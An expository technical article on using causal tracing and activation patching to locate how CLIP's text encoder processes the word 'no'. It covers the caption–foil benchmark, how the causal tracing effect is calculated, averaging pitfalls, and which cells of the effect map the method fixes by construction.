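# Causal Tracing in CLIP Text Encoders: Measuring and Interpreting Layer Effects

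## CLIP's text encoder, captions and foils

Causal tracing identifies which internal states of a neural network affect its output. An experimenter runs the network on two nearly identical inputs, copies one state from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. Repeating this for every layer and word produces a map of the effects. The method comes from research on language models. Since 2024, researchers have also applied it to the text encoder of CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 that rates how well a text matches an image. Much of that work concerns the word "no".

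### How CLIP scores an image against a text

CLIP consists of two separate networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them times a constant:

$$S(I,t)=\tau\,\frac{f(I)\cdot g(t)}{\lVert f(I)\rVert\,\lVert g(t)\rVert}$$

Here $f(I)$ is the image vector, $g(t)$ is the text vector, and $\tau$ is a learned scale factor capped at 100. Nothing passes between the two encoders before this last step. The text encoder therefore processes the "no" in "There are no giraffes" without any information about the image, and it produces the same vector for the sentence whether the picture shows a savannah or a car park.

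Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million image–text pairs with a contrastive loss. A batch of N pairs yields N × N combinations of image and text, and the loss raises the scores of the N true pairs and lowers those of the other N² − N. The model is thus trained to match each image to its own caption among the N in the batch, and each caption to its own image. The wrong captions belong to other pictures in the batch and usually differ from the right one in nearly every content word, which matters a good deal for negation.

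### "There are no giraffes" inside the text encoder

The text encoder is a transformer, the architecture behind GPT. A tokeniser first cuts the sentence into tokens (common words, or fragments of rarer ones), then adds a start token at the front and an end-of-text (EOT) token at the end. If "giraffes" stays whole, the sentence "There are no giraffes." fills seven positions: start, "there", "are", "no", "giraffes", the full stop and EOT. The encoder looks up a learned vector for each token and adds another vector that marks its position. The resulting vectors, each 512 numbers long in the base model, are layer 0. At this point the vector at "no" holds only the word's identity and its position.

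Twelve blocks follow, all of one design but each with its own weights. A block has two parts. Attention, which in the base model has eight parallel heads, brings in information from other positions; the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a small two-layer network that works on each position by itself. Both parts add their output to the vector already there. For GPT, which shares this arrangement, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write it as

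$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state, the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $a$ and $m$ are the contributions of attention and MLP. Because every block only adds, researchers also call the sequence of hidden states at a position the residual stream. The state at "no" after layer 3 is the original embedding plus three attention outputs and three MLP outputs. The embedding stays in the sum unless some later block writes a vector that cancels it. Counting layer 0, the giraffe sentence produces 13 states at each of seven positions, 91 in all.

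Attention in CLIP's text encoder has a causal mask, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. Radford and colleagues kept the mask so that they could start from a pretrained language model or add a language-modelling objective. Because of the mask, the states at the start token, "there" and "are" cannot depend on "no", and they are identical to those in "There are some giraffes". The three positions after "no" can depend on it, but only through attention, since an MLP processes each position separately.

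After the twelfth block, CLIP uses only the state at EOT. It normalises that state and multiplies it by a learned matrix to get the text vector $g(t)$. EOT is a sensible choice because it is the only position that has access to the whole sentence under the mask. The word "no", at the fourth position, can therefore change the score only by affecting the state at EOT, the seventh position, within the twelve blocks.

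### The caption–foil test

Testing this requires pairs of sentences that differ in the negator and as little else as possible. *VALSE* (Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of minimally different sentences covering six linguistic phenomena. Each item has an image, a true caption, and a foil, which is a minimally altered version of the caption that is false. The existence task tests negation. *VALSE* built it from "how many" questions in an existing set of questions about images, turning each question and its answer into a statement. For example, "How many animals are shown?" with the answer 0 became "There are 0 animals shown". Replacing the numeral with "no" gave the caption, and deleting it gave the foil, "There are animals shown". Where the answer was one or more, the roles were reversed. Three annotators judged every item without knowing which sentence was the caption,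 and an item was kept if at least two of them chose the caption and rejected the foil. Of 534 candidates, 505 passed.

A model passes an item if it gives the caption the higher score. For CLIP the natural measure is the classification score

$$d = S(I,\text{caption}) - S(I,\text{foil})$$

which is positive when the model is right. With $\tau$ at its cap of 100, a $d$ of 1 is a cosine gap of only 0.01, so the quantities involved are small. Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, made the existence task the basis of their causal tracing study, and count 249 items with the negation in the foil and 256 with it in the caption. They also inserted "some" into plural sentences without a negator, so that "There are some giraffes" and "There are no giraffes" line up token by token.

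Negation suits this kind of test because one short word reverses the truth of a sentence without changing its subject matter, so matching nouns to objects doesn't help a model. The sentence with "no" is the caption in about half the items and the foil in the rest, so a model that always rejected it would get only about half the items right. Park, Lee and colleagues point out in *Know "No" Better* that two other benchmarks, CREPE Negate and CC-Neg, treat every negated caption as false, and that a model with no access to the images can beat vision-language models on them. VALSE covers only part of negation, since it tests one negator, "no", and one kind of claim, that an object exists.

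CLIP's result on the task is mediocre. Parcalabescu and colleagues measured 66.9%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-1, a language model that received no image and simply chose the more predictable sentence, reached 61.8%. A model can therefore get most of the way from chance to CLIP's score using wording alone, though this does not prove that CLIP relies on the same cues. ViLBERT 12-in-1, which mixes image and text information inside the network, scored 95.6%, so the items are not too hard or too noisy to solve. Park and colleagues found that a larger CLIP did worse, with 71.0% for the small ViT-B/32 version and 66.9% for the much larger ViT-L/14.

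### How well CLIP handles negation today

CLIP does worse on harder tests. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) introduced NegBench, a benchmark of 79,000 examples, in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*. One of its tasks gives four descriptions of an image and asks which is true. The correct description may say that an object is present ("This image includes A"), that one is absent ("This image does not include B"), or both. The most recent figures for unmodified CLIP on these questions come from Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*. They tested two versions of the ViT-B/32 model, OpenAI's original and one trained on the public LAION-2B data. The questions use images from the COCO and VOC2007 collections.

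| Accuracy of unmodified CLIP (chance: 25%) | Right answer affirms | Affirms and denies | Only denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, COCO | 69.1% | 39.3% | 6.8% |
| OpenAI CLIP, VOC2007 | 82.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% |
| LAION-2B CLIP, COCO | 44.5% | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| LAION-2B CLIP, VOC2007 | 66.3% | 37.0% | 5.4% |

A score of 6.8% is far below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. CLIP systematically favors descriptions that name something in the picture, including descriptions that deny it is there, a tendency that Alhamoud and colleagues call affirmation bias. The existence task in VALSE conceals this bias because caption and foil name the same object, so the effect of naming it cancels out of $d$, leaving only the small effect of "no" itself.

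The reasons training produces such a model are fairly well understood. Captions seldom mention what is missing from a picture. Park and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection used to train open versions of CLIP, and found negation in 0.70% of its captions, often in phrases unrelated to the picture, such as the advertising line "You will NOT fail with this technique". OpenAI's training data may differ in detail. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* that even a very large batch rarely contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass", so a model that treats captions as bags of words can reach a low loss without distinguishing the two.

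Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Know-Thy-Not*, go further and argue that the training objective itself gives no reason to penalise a denied object. Suppose that an image vector is a sum of concepts, each present to some degree $\alpha \geq 0$, and that a text vector gives each concept a weight $\beta$. Two images show the same car, but the second also has a traffic light. For the query "a car but no traffic light", the first image's score exceeds the second's by $-\alpha\beta$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the values for the traffic light, so the query works only if $\beta$ is negative. But the training images that truly match such a caption contain no traffic light, so $\alpha$ is zero in all of them and pulling matching pairs together never pushes $\beta$ below zero. At best, $\beta$ is zero and the text vector ignores traffic lights. The proof covers only an idealised model and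 the half of the loss that rewards true pairs. Kim, Choi and colleagues argue separately that training on deliberately difficult wrong captions teaches a general offset for negated sentences, not rejection of the particular object. The distinction between ignoring an object and rejecting it is still useful for VALSE. On a picture of giraffes, a text vector that gives giraffes slightly less weight already scores lower than one that gives them more, so CLIP can get that item right without understanding negation.

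The image encoder seems to be less of an obstacle. Pokhrel and colleagues left OpenAI's CLIP frozen and used a small separate program to find the negated phrase. They then had CLIP score only affirmative text and counted evidence for the negated object against the description. Overall accuracy on the COCO questions rose from 39.3% to 70.3%, and to 78.7% when the method could also compare the four options with one another. The image encoder had evidently captured which objects were present. The failure occurs in the text encoder, when it compresses a negated sentence into one vector.

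### From mediation analysis to causal tracing

Finding where "no" takes effect inside that encoder requires an intervention. A trained classifier can read a property off the hidden states, but Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, stress that this shows only a correlation, since the information may be there by coincidence and the model may not use it. They borrowed mediation analysis from causal inference. In an example from Judea Pearl, a drug affects a disease directly but also gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, which affects the disease too. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its effect through the aspirin, which is called a mediator.

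In a language model, a neuron or an attention head can be the mediator, as the aspirin was. Vig and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening "The nurse said that" and divided the probability that the next word was "he" by the probability that it was "she". The ratio was about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse" it was about 13.1, and this change is the total effect of swapping the word. To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the sentence but set one component to the value it would have had with "man". The resulting change in the ratio is the effect that passes through that component. This method is essentially activation patching, and it is cleaner in a network than in a clinical trial because researchers can run the same sentence under both conditions.

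Meng and colleagues turned the idea into a systematic search, which they named causal tracing, to find where GPT models recall facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. A clean run records every hidden state for the prompt. A corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which damages the prediction. A third run keeps the noise but restores one hidden state to its clean value, to measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the state at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. States at the prompt's final token in the last layers also had strong effects, which Meng and colleagues call unsurprising because the model computes its prediction from that position.

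Quantmeyer and colleagues applied the procedure to CLIP with two changes. Their second run uses a sentence without the negator instead of a noisy prompt, and they measure the effect of a patch as the share of $d$ that it reproduces. The result is again a map of layers and positions, which is easily taken to show where the encoder processes negation. Other papers already rely on similar interpretations. *NAST* (2026), on medical vision-language models, uses causal tracing to locate "negation-sensitive components" in CLIP's text encoder as part of a method for selective training on chest X-rays. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the front layers improves accuracy on negation more than fine-tuning the later ones, and takes this as a sign that the front layers are better at learning negation.

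A large effect at a layer may not show that the layer processes the concept. Vig and colleagues found that the middle layers of GPT-2 had the largest effects when they patched attention heads, but that the embeddings and the first layer did when they patched neurons at the profession word. An embedding has not yet passed through any attention or MLP. Replacing the embedding of "some" with that of "no" changes CLIP's score because it changes which word the encoder goes on to process.

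## How the causal tracing effect is calculated

The causal tracing effect (CTE) is the share of the score difference between two sentences that copying one hidden state reproduces. Measuring it requires an image, two sentences and many reruns of the text encoder, without changing the model's weights.

### The procedure

Take a photograph of giraffes with the caption "There are some giraffes." and the foil "There are no giraffes." Quantmeyer and colleagues proceed as follows:

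1. Encode the image. Its vector stays the same throughout.
2. Run the text encoder on both sentences. Record the two similarity scores and store the hidden state at every layer and position, 91 states for each sentence.
3. Run the encoder on "There are some giraffes." again, but stop at one layer $l$ and overwrite the state at one position $p$ with the stored state from the same layer and position of the "no" run. The other six positions keep their own states.
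4. Let the remaining blocks compute as usual from this mixture, and record the new similarity to the image, $S^{*}$.
5. Undo the change and repeat for the next layer or position, until all 91 combinations have a score.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the run that supplies the state the source and the run that receives it the destination. Quantmeyer and colleagues always use the sentence with "no" as the source, whether or not it is true. For example, if the picture shows an empty street and the caption is "There are no people.", they copy states from the caption's run into the run on the foil, "There are some people."

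### Matching the lengths of the two sentences

Step 3 assumes that each position holds the same word in both sentences, apart from the negator. The original plural sentences in VALSE break this assumption. "There are giraffes." has six tokens, and its fourth is the noun, while the foil's fourth is "no". A patch at the fourth position would overwrite the noun with the negator, and a patch at the sixth would overwrite EOT with a full stop.

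Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, therefore require the replacement words to have as many tokens as the words they replace. Plural sentences need "some" inserted to match, while singular ones such as "There is a giraffe" already do. Quantmeyer and colleagues dropped 15 items that did not fit the pattern "There is/are no", leaving 490. The rewording lowered CLIP's accuracy only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.6%. For chest X-rays, *NAST* pairs "There is no edema" with "There is severe edema", on the grounds that "some" is vague and "severe" makes a clearer contrast.

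The choice of filler word affects what the experiment measures. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching finds the activations that process the difference between the two prompts, whatever that difference is. In the X-ray sentences, copying a state from the "no" run both adds a negation and removes a claim about severity, and CLIP's score may respond to either. "Some" has less meaning of its own, so using it as the filler isolates negation better.

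Another option is to leave the lengths unequal and map positions in one prompt to positions in the other. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of how a language model chooses between short-term and long-term options, pairs fixed landmarks in the two prompts and interpolates between them. This could match noun with noun and EOT with EOT in VALSE. But "no" would have no counterpart in "There are giraffes.", so the most interesting position could not be patched. A state copied to a different position would also retain some of its old position vector. For a one-word negator, a filler word seems the better compromise.

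### From scores to CTE

The denominator is the classification score $d$ from the unpatched runs, the caption's score minus the foil's. The numerator, $d^{*}$, is the part of this difference that the patch reproduces. It has two forms, because the patched run may be a run on the caption or on the foil:

$$d^{*} = S(I,\text{caption}) - S^{*} \quad \text{(negation in the foil)}$$

$$d^{*} = S^{*} - S(I,\text{foil}) \quad \text{(negation in the caption)}$$

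$$\mathrm{CTE}(l,p) = \frac{d^{*}}{d}$$

The two forms are really one formula. Write $S_{\text{no}}$ for the score of the sentence with the negator and $S_{\text{some}}$ for the score of the other. Substituting these into either version gives

$$\mathrm{CTE}(l,p) = \frac{S^{*} - S_{\text{some}}}{S_{\text{no}} - S_{\text{some}}}$$

The patched run starts from the score of the "some" sentence, and CTE measures how far copying one state moves that score towards the score of the "no" sentence. The formula no longer takes into account which sentence is true.

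Suppose the giraffe caption scores 24 and the foil 22, so $d$ is 2. If copying the state at "no" after some early layer lowers the caption's score to 22.2, then $d^{*}$ is 1.8 and CTE is 0.9. If another patch lowers it only to 23.2, $d^{*}$ is 0.8 and CTE is 0.4. The table adds four less tidy cases, also with invented scores and with the negation in the foil.

| Case | Caption | Foil | $d$ | Patched score | CTE |
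|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the whole difference | 24 | 22 | 2 | 22.2 | 0.9 |
| Less than half of it | 24 | 22 | 2 | 23.2 | 0.4 |
| Overshoot | 24 | 22 | 2 | 21.6 | 1.2 |
| Wrong direction | 24 | 22 | 2 | 24.4 | −0.2 |
| Tiny $d$ | 24 | 23.9 | 0.1 | 23.8 | 2 |
| CLIP prefers the foil | 22 | 24 | −2 | 23.8 | 0.9 |

CTE is a proportion only in a loose sense, because it isn't limited to values between 0 and 1. A patched run combines one state from the "no" sentence with six from the "some" sentence. Neither sentence produces this combination on its own, and the later blocks may turn it into a score outside the range between the two original scores.

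The last row is easy to misread. When CLIP wrongly prefers the foil, $d$ is negative, but a patch that moves the score towards that of the "no" sentence makes $d^{*}$ negative too, so the ratio is positive. A CTE of 0.9 then means that the state reproduces 90% of CLIP's mistake. Because the CTE is measured relative to the model's own preference, right or wrong, pooling correct and incorrect items hides whether the state reproduces correct answers or mistakes. Quantmeyer and colleagues therefore analyse the two groups separately.

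### CTE and the recovery ratio

Most patching studies of language models report a recovery ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Zhang and Nanda apply this ratio to the logit difference, the gap between a model's raw scores for the right and the wrong answer. A value of 0 means the patch left the corrupted run unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) use the same ratio on CLIP's image encoder. They add noise to a picture, restore one state from the clean run, and measure how much of the lost similarity to a text comes back. In one example, restoring a single state recovered 0.718 of the lost similarity.

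CTE is the same quantity if "clean" stands for the source run and "corrupted" for the destination. Put $S_{\text{no}}$ in place of the clean score and $S_{\text{some}}$ in place of the corrupted one, and $R$ turns into the formula for CTE. The labels cause confusion because in the giraffe example the true sentence is the one without "no", and most people would call that one clean. Under this labelling the patch carries a corrupted state into a clean run, and

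$$\mathrm{CTE} = \frac{\text{clean} - \text{patched}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = 1 - R$$

A patched score of 22.2 then gives an $R$ of 0.1 and a CTE of 0.9 for the same run. *Temporal Preference Concepts* calls the two expressions recovery and disruption. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, also patch corrupted states into clean runs and plot $1 - R$. A 1 on their map means the model behaves as if it had received the corrupted prompt.

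Copying a state from the "some" run into the "no" run is a separate computation, and its score can't be derived from the score for the opposite direction. Copying from "no" into "some" tests whether the state is sufficient to produce the effect of "no", while the reverse tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with logic gates, and their example also applies to CLIP. Suppose the state at EOT reflects the negation only if both the noun and the full stop carry it. Copying the noun's state from the "no" run into the "some" run then has no effect, because the full stop still lacks the negation, so the share reproduced is 0. Copying the noun's state the other way removes the effect of "no", so the share is 1. If the noun or the full stop were enough alone, the two results would be swapped.

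The gap can be wide. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports that, in a 36-layer language model, average disruption exceeded average recovery by as much as 0.39 for residual stream states around layers 22 and 23.

This matters for reading *NAST*, whose printed formula is

$$\mathrm{CTE}(l,p) = \frac{S(I,\text{caption}) - S^{*}}{S(I,\text{caption}) - S(I,\text{foil})}$$

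where $S^{*}$ always comes from a run on the correct caption with a state from the foil. If the disease is present, the foil contains "no" and the calculation matches that of Quantmeyer and colleagues. If the disease is absent, the caption is "There is no edema", and the formula copies states from "There is severe edema" into it. It then measures how much of the effect is lost when one state loses its negation. *NAST* averages both kinds of item, 5,013 pairs in all, so its scores as defined are a blend of sufficiency and necessity. The code may well swap the sentences, since *NAST* presents the method as following Quantmeyer and colleagues, but the formula doesn't.

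### Small differences and averages over items

Dividing by $d$ makes items comparable but makes CTE unstable when $d$ is close to zero. With scores of 24 and 23.9, $d$ is 0.1, so a patch that moves the score by 0.2 gets a CTE of 2. If $d$ were 2, the same patch effect would give a CTE of 0.1. At CLIP's usual scale, 0.2 is a change of only 0.002 in the cosine, so a CTE of 2 may reflect a tiny shift in the text vector. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) reports this problem for models whose scores lie close together, as CLIP's do on VALSE.

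Of the 490 VALSE items, 295 have a small $d$, between −1 and 1. Another 153 have a $d$ above 1, and 42 have a $d$ of −1 or below. Quantmeyer and colleagues draw their effect maps from the 153 clearly correct items, where a score change of 0.2 produces an effect of at most 0.2. The maps therefore describe less than a third of the benchmark, the part on which CLIP does well. Quantmeyer and colleagues also say that the method fails when the effect to be traced is absent. *NAST* chose its pairs by how certain and how severe the diagnosis was, and mentions no threshold for $d$.

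Small denominators do most damage when a researcher averages over items. Quantmeyer and colleagues calculate CTE for each item and then take the mean, which gives a mean of ratios. The alternative is to add up all the $d^{*}$ and divide by the sum of all the $d$, a ratio of means:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{d^{*}_i}{d_i} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\sum_i d^{*}_i}{\sum_i d_i} = \sum_i \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}\,\mathrm{CTE}_i$$

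The right-hand side shows that the ratio of means is also an average of the individual CTEs, but weighted by each item's $d$, so an item on which the two sentences score almost the same has little effect on the result. For example, if two items each have a $d$ of 2 and a CTE of 0.4, and a third has a $d$ of 0.1 and a CTE of 2, the mean of ratios is 0.93 and the ratio of means is 0.44.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found the same discrepancy in real data. They studied a set of components in GPT-2 that is supposed to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". They measured the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remains when everything outside this set is ablated. Calculating this percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher results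 than dividing the ablated model's average logit difference by the full model's. For a few prompts, the percentage was in the tens of thousands.

A ratio of means is safer only when the $d$ values share a sign. For example, if one item has a $d$ of 2 and a CTE of 0.4, and another has a $d$ of −1.9 and a CTE of 0.3, the $d^{*}$ values sum to 0.23 and the $d$ values sum to 0.1. The ratio of means is then 2.3, far above either item's CTE. VALSE contains many items of each sign, so using this method would also require separating the correct items from the incorrect ones.

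Other studies guard against small denominators in different ways. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) discards the affected pairs, keeping 229 of 256 in one experiment. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) leaves its ratios unclipped and reports that no denominator is below $10^{-6}$, which rules out division by zero but not denominators small enough to inflate the result. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses a ratio of means and resamples repeatedly to check that the denominator is always positive.

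In its main results, *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge* replaces the ratio with a test of whether the patched model still ranks the right text above the wrong one. The result can't become arbitrarily large, but it is coarse. In the giraffe example, a patch that lowers the caption's score from 24 to 22.2 reproduces 90% of the difference, but a ranking test would show no effect because the caption still scores above the foil's 22. For CLIP, requiring a minimum $d$ and reporting the raw $d^{*}$ loses less information.

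### From a map to one number per layer

Sentences in VALSE differ in length, so their maps don't line up either. They all begin with the start token, "There", "is" or "are", "no" or its substitute, and the first token of the subject, and they all end with a full stop and EOT. Quantmeyer and colleagues average the CTEs of any tokens in between into one position called "further subject tokens". In "There are no tennis players." this position holds "players". An item with no tokens in between gets a CTE of 0 there. The average over items weights this position by the number of tokens it stands for, so longer subjects count for more. The resulting map has 13 layers and eight positions, and a single cell may combine the second word of one subject with the fourth word of another.

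Quantmeyer and colleagues summarise a whole layer by the standard deviation of its CTEs over the positions from the negator onwards. They use it to measure localisation, since it is high when one position reproduces the full effect and the others reproduce none of it, and zero when all positions have the same effect. *NAST* uses the mean instead.

The mean and standard deviation can rank layers in opposite orders. For example, across the four positions "no", "giraffes", full stop and EOT, a layer with CTEs of 1, 0, 0 and 0 has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. A layer with a CTE of 0.6 at every position has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0. The second layer has more than twice the mean effect, but its standard deviation indicates no localisation. Neither summary records where the effect is, so a layer with its whole effect at EOT has the same mean and standard deviation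 as one with its whole effect at "no".

The result also depends on which token positions are averaged, and *NAST* describes them in two ways. In the text, the average is over "negation-bearing tokens", but in the caption of the effect map, it is over all token positions. The causal mask fixes the effect at zero for the three positions before "no", so including them would shrink every layer's mean by the same factor in sentences of equal length and would not change the ranking. But if "negation-bearing" refers only to the word "no", the average excludes the effect at EOT, and the late layers would look much weaker.

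*NAST* then rescales the layer means $\mathrm{CTE}_l$ to the range from 0 to 1, a step known as min–max scaling:

$$\alpha_l = \frac{\mathrm{CTE}_l - \min_k \mathrm{CTE}_k}{\max_k \mathrm{CTE}_k - \min_k \mathrm{CTE}_k}$$

The index $k$ runs over all layers of the text encoder. The layer with the largest mean gets 1 and the layer with the smallest gets 0, however close together the means are. Means of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and so do means of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10. A scaled score of 0 therefore does not mean that patching the layer had no effect. In the first example, the layer that scores 0 has a mean that is 93% of the highest. This matters for *NAST*, which uses the scaled scores to decide how strongly to train each layer.

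## What the effect map must show by construction

For "There are no giraffes.", the procedure itself fixes the values of 47 of the map's 91 cells, whatever the encoder has learned. These cells include the full effects at "no" in layer 0 and at EOT in the last layer. Derivations below without a named source are original and use only the definition of CTE and the structure of CLIP's text encoder.

### The cells that are fixed in advance

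CTE is 0 at every layer for the three positions before "no", because the causal mask makes their states identical in the two runs. Quantmeyer and colleagues mention this in a footnote.

At layer 0 the two sentences differ only in the embedding at the fourth position. Copying that embedding from the "no" run into the "some" run makes the two inputs identical. All twelve blocks then compute the same values as for the "no" sentence, so the patched score equals $S_{\text{no}}$ and CTE is exactly 1. The other six positions hold the same embeddings in both runs, so their CTE is 0.

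The last layer mirrors the first. CLIP builds the text vector from the state at EOT alone, so copying that state after block 12 gives the "no" sentence's text vector and a CTE of 1, while copying any other state gives 0. Meng and colleagues remark that in GPT, too, restoring the last vector at the last token naturally restores the original scores in full. Writing $p_{\text{no}}$ and $p_{\text{EOT}}$ for the two positions:

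$$\mathrm{CTE}(l,p)=0 \ \text{ for } p<p_{\text{no}}, \qquad \mathrm{CTE}(0,p_{\text{no}})=1, \qquad \mathrm{CTE}(12,p_{\text{EOT}})=1$$

The three early positions account for 39 of the cells fixed by construction, and the other four positions account for eight more in the two outer layers. The values of the remaining 44 cells, in layers 1 to 11, depend on the model.

Copying all seven states at any layer $l$ also gives a CTE of 1 by construction, because the blocks after layer $l$ receive only those states. Copying just the four from "no" onwards gives the same result. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* patches the residual stream at only one position, on the grounds that patching all positions is uninformative.

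None of these arguments depends on negation. They also hold if the foil contains "two giraffes" or, with the columns shifted by one, "some zebras". They hold for items that CLIP gets wrong and for an encoder with random weights, provided the two scores differ so that the ratio is defined. An effect of 1 at the changed word in layer 0 is therefore not evidence that CLIP processes negation.

Gao and Gao (2026) prove a closely related result in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They studied how language models learn from examples in a prompt to label sentences with invented words, and they swapped the two labels throughout. In attention, other positions read a token through its key and value, two vectors computed from the token's state. Copying the keys and values at the label tokens from one run (the source run) into the other at every layer reproduced the whole effect of the swap, a change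 of 7.18 nats (units of log-probability) in one model. The proof is by induction over layers. If every unchanged position matches the source run at a layer's input, and reads the source run's keys and values at the changed positions, it also matches at the layer's output. The argument doesn't depend on the learned weights, so the exact recovery "only checks the harness", meaning the patching code.

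This check is worth running. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) points out that for GPT-NeoX, a family of language models, the usual software returns the last hidden state after the final normalisation but the earlier ones before it. An experimenter who reads one kind of state and writes the other gets no error message. In CLIP, inserting a normalised state before the final normalisation would generally move the last layer's CTE at EOT away from 1.

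The general shape of the map, with effects that start at the changed input and finish at the readout, also appears in a model that doesn't process text. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) traces a transformer that makes predictions from tables. Patching the altered input column recovers over 100% of the effect in layers 0 to 4, while patching the label column recovers almost nothing in early layers and about 100% at layer 17. These patches copy attention outputs, so the exact values are not fixed by construction, but the progression is the same.

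### Carrying information and computing with it

Quantmeyer and colleagues interpret their results by the rule that patching a layer and position visibly affects the output if and only if that layer and position specialise in processing negation. Layer 0 is a counterexample because patching the embedding at "no" has an effect of 1, even though that embedding only carries information that later blocks need.

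After a patch at "no" in layer $l$, that position can attend only to itself and the three earlier positions, whose states are the same in both runs. Its states in all later layers therefore match those of the "no" run exactly. The patch changes what later positions read from "no" in blocks $l+1$ to 12, but not in blocks 1 to $l$. So $\mathrm{CTE}(l,p_{\text{no}})$ is the share of the effect that the reads in those later blocks can reproduce on their own. These include all 12 blocks at layer 0 and none at layer 12. For any encoder and any changed word before EOT, the column at that word must therefore begin at 1 and end at 0, and the column at EOT must begin at 0 and end at 1.

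The effect map doesn't show how much a block changes the vector at the position of "no". If no later position attends to "no" before block 4, the CTE there is exactly 1 in layers 0 to 3, whether the first three blocks change the vector greatly or add nothing to it.

The mask also limits what those blocks can do. "Giraffes" comes after "no", so the state at "no" contains nothing about giraffes. After the rewording, every "no" sentence in VALSE begins with "There is no" or "There are no", so the experimenter copies only two different vectors per layer at this position. In *NAST* all the negated captions begin with "There is no", so all 13 diseases share one vector per layer. That vector may represent the start of a denial, but the blocks cannot apply the denial to edema at that position. *NAST* nevertheless concludes from its early peak that the early layers do most of the computation relevant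 to negation.

A toy encoder makes the gap concrete. Take "There are no tennis players.", which has five positions from the negator onwards, and give each state three slots, for negation, noun and verdict. The encoder works as follows:

- At layer 0, the negation slot at the fourth position is 1 for "no" and 0 for "some".
- Block 4 copies this slot to EOT by attention.
- In block 8, attention at EOT fetches the noun, and the MLP combines it with the negation. The verdict slot becomes positive for "some tennis players" and negative for "no tennis players".
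- The other ten blocks add nothing, and the text vector consists of the verdict slot at EOT.

| Layer | "no" | "tennis" | "players" | Full stop | EOT | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4–7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 9–12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A patch at "no" works up to layer 3, because block 4 then copies the patched slot. At layer 4 the patch comes too late. At EOT, the state after layer 7 holds only the fact that the sentence contains "no". Block 8 alone applies the negation to the tennis players, and the state after layer 8 holds the result. Copying either state gives the score of the "no" sentence, so the table does not show where the negation is applied. Moving that step to block 5 or block 12 would not change any cell. The cells do show the move from one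 position to another at layer 4, but the mean and the standard deviation do not, because they are the same in all 13 layers.

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) ran into the same limit in a real language model. It examines how Llama-3.1-8B chooses between what its prompt states and what it already knows. Copying whole residual states showed that layer 16 was the latest layer at which the swap still worked for the instruction about which source to follow. Copying could not show that attention in layers 13 to 16 had brought that instruction in, or that layer 24 suppressed one of the answers. The paper found those steps through other experiments.

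Meng and colleagues directly tested whether a restored state's effect depends on later computation. They restored a clean state at the subject's last token, as in their main experiment, but held the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs, so the early states had mattered because of what later MLPs did with them. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly argues that activation patching identifies where information becomes causally effective while the model runs, but that finding its source in the model's parameters takes a different intervention.

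### Effects that don't add up

In the toy encoder the effects in each layer sum to 1. A trained encoder need not behave like this, because the identity for whole layers fixes only the result of patching all positions together. For two positions $a$ and $b$ that between them carry the whole difference,

$$1 = \mathrm{CTE}(a) + \mathrm{CTE}(b) + I_{ab}$$

where $I_{ab}$ is an interaction, the part of the joint effect that the two single patches miss or count twice. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove the general version for any number of components. The joint effect is the sum of the single effects plus an interaction term for every group of two or more.

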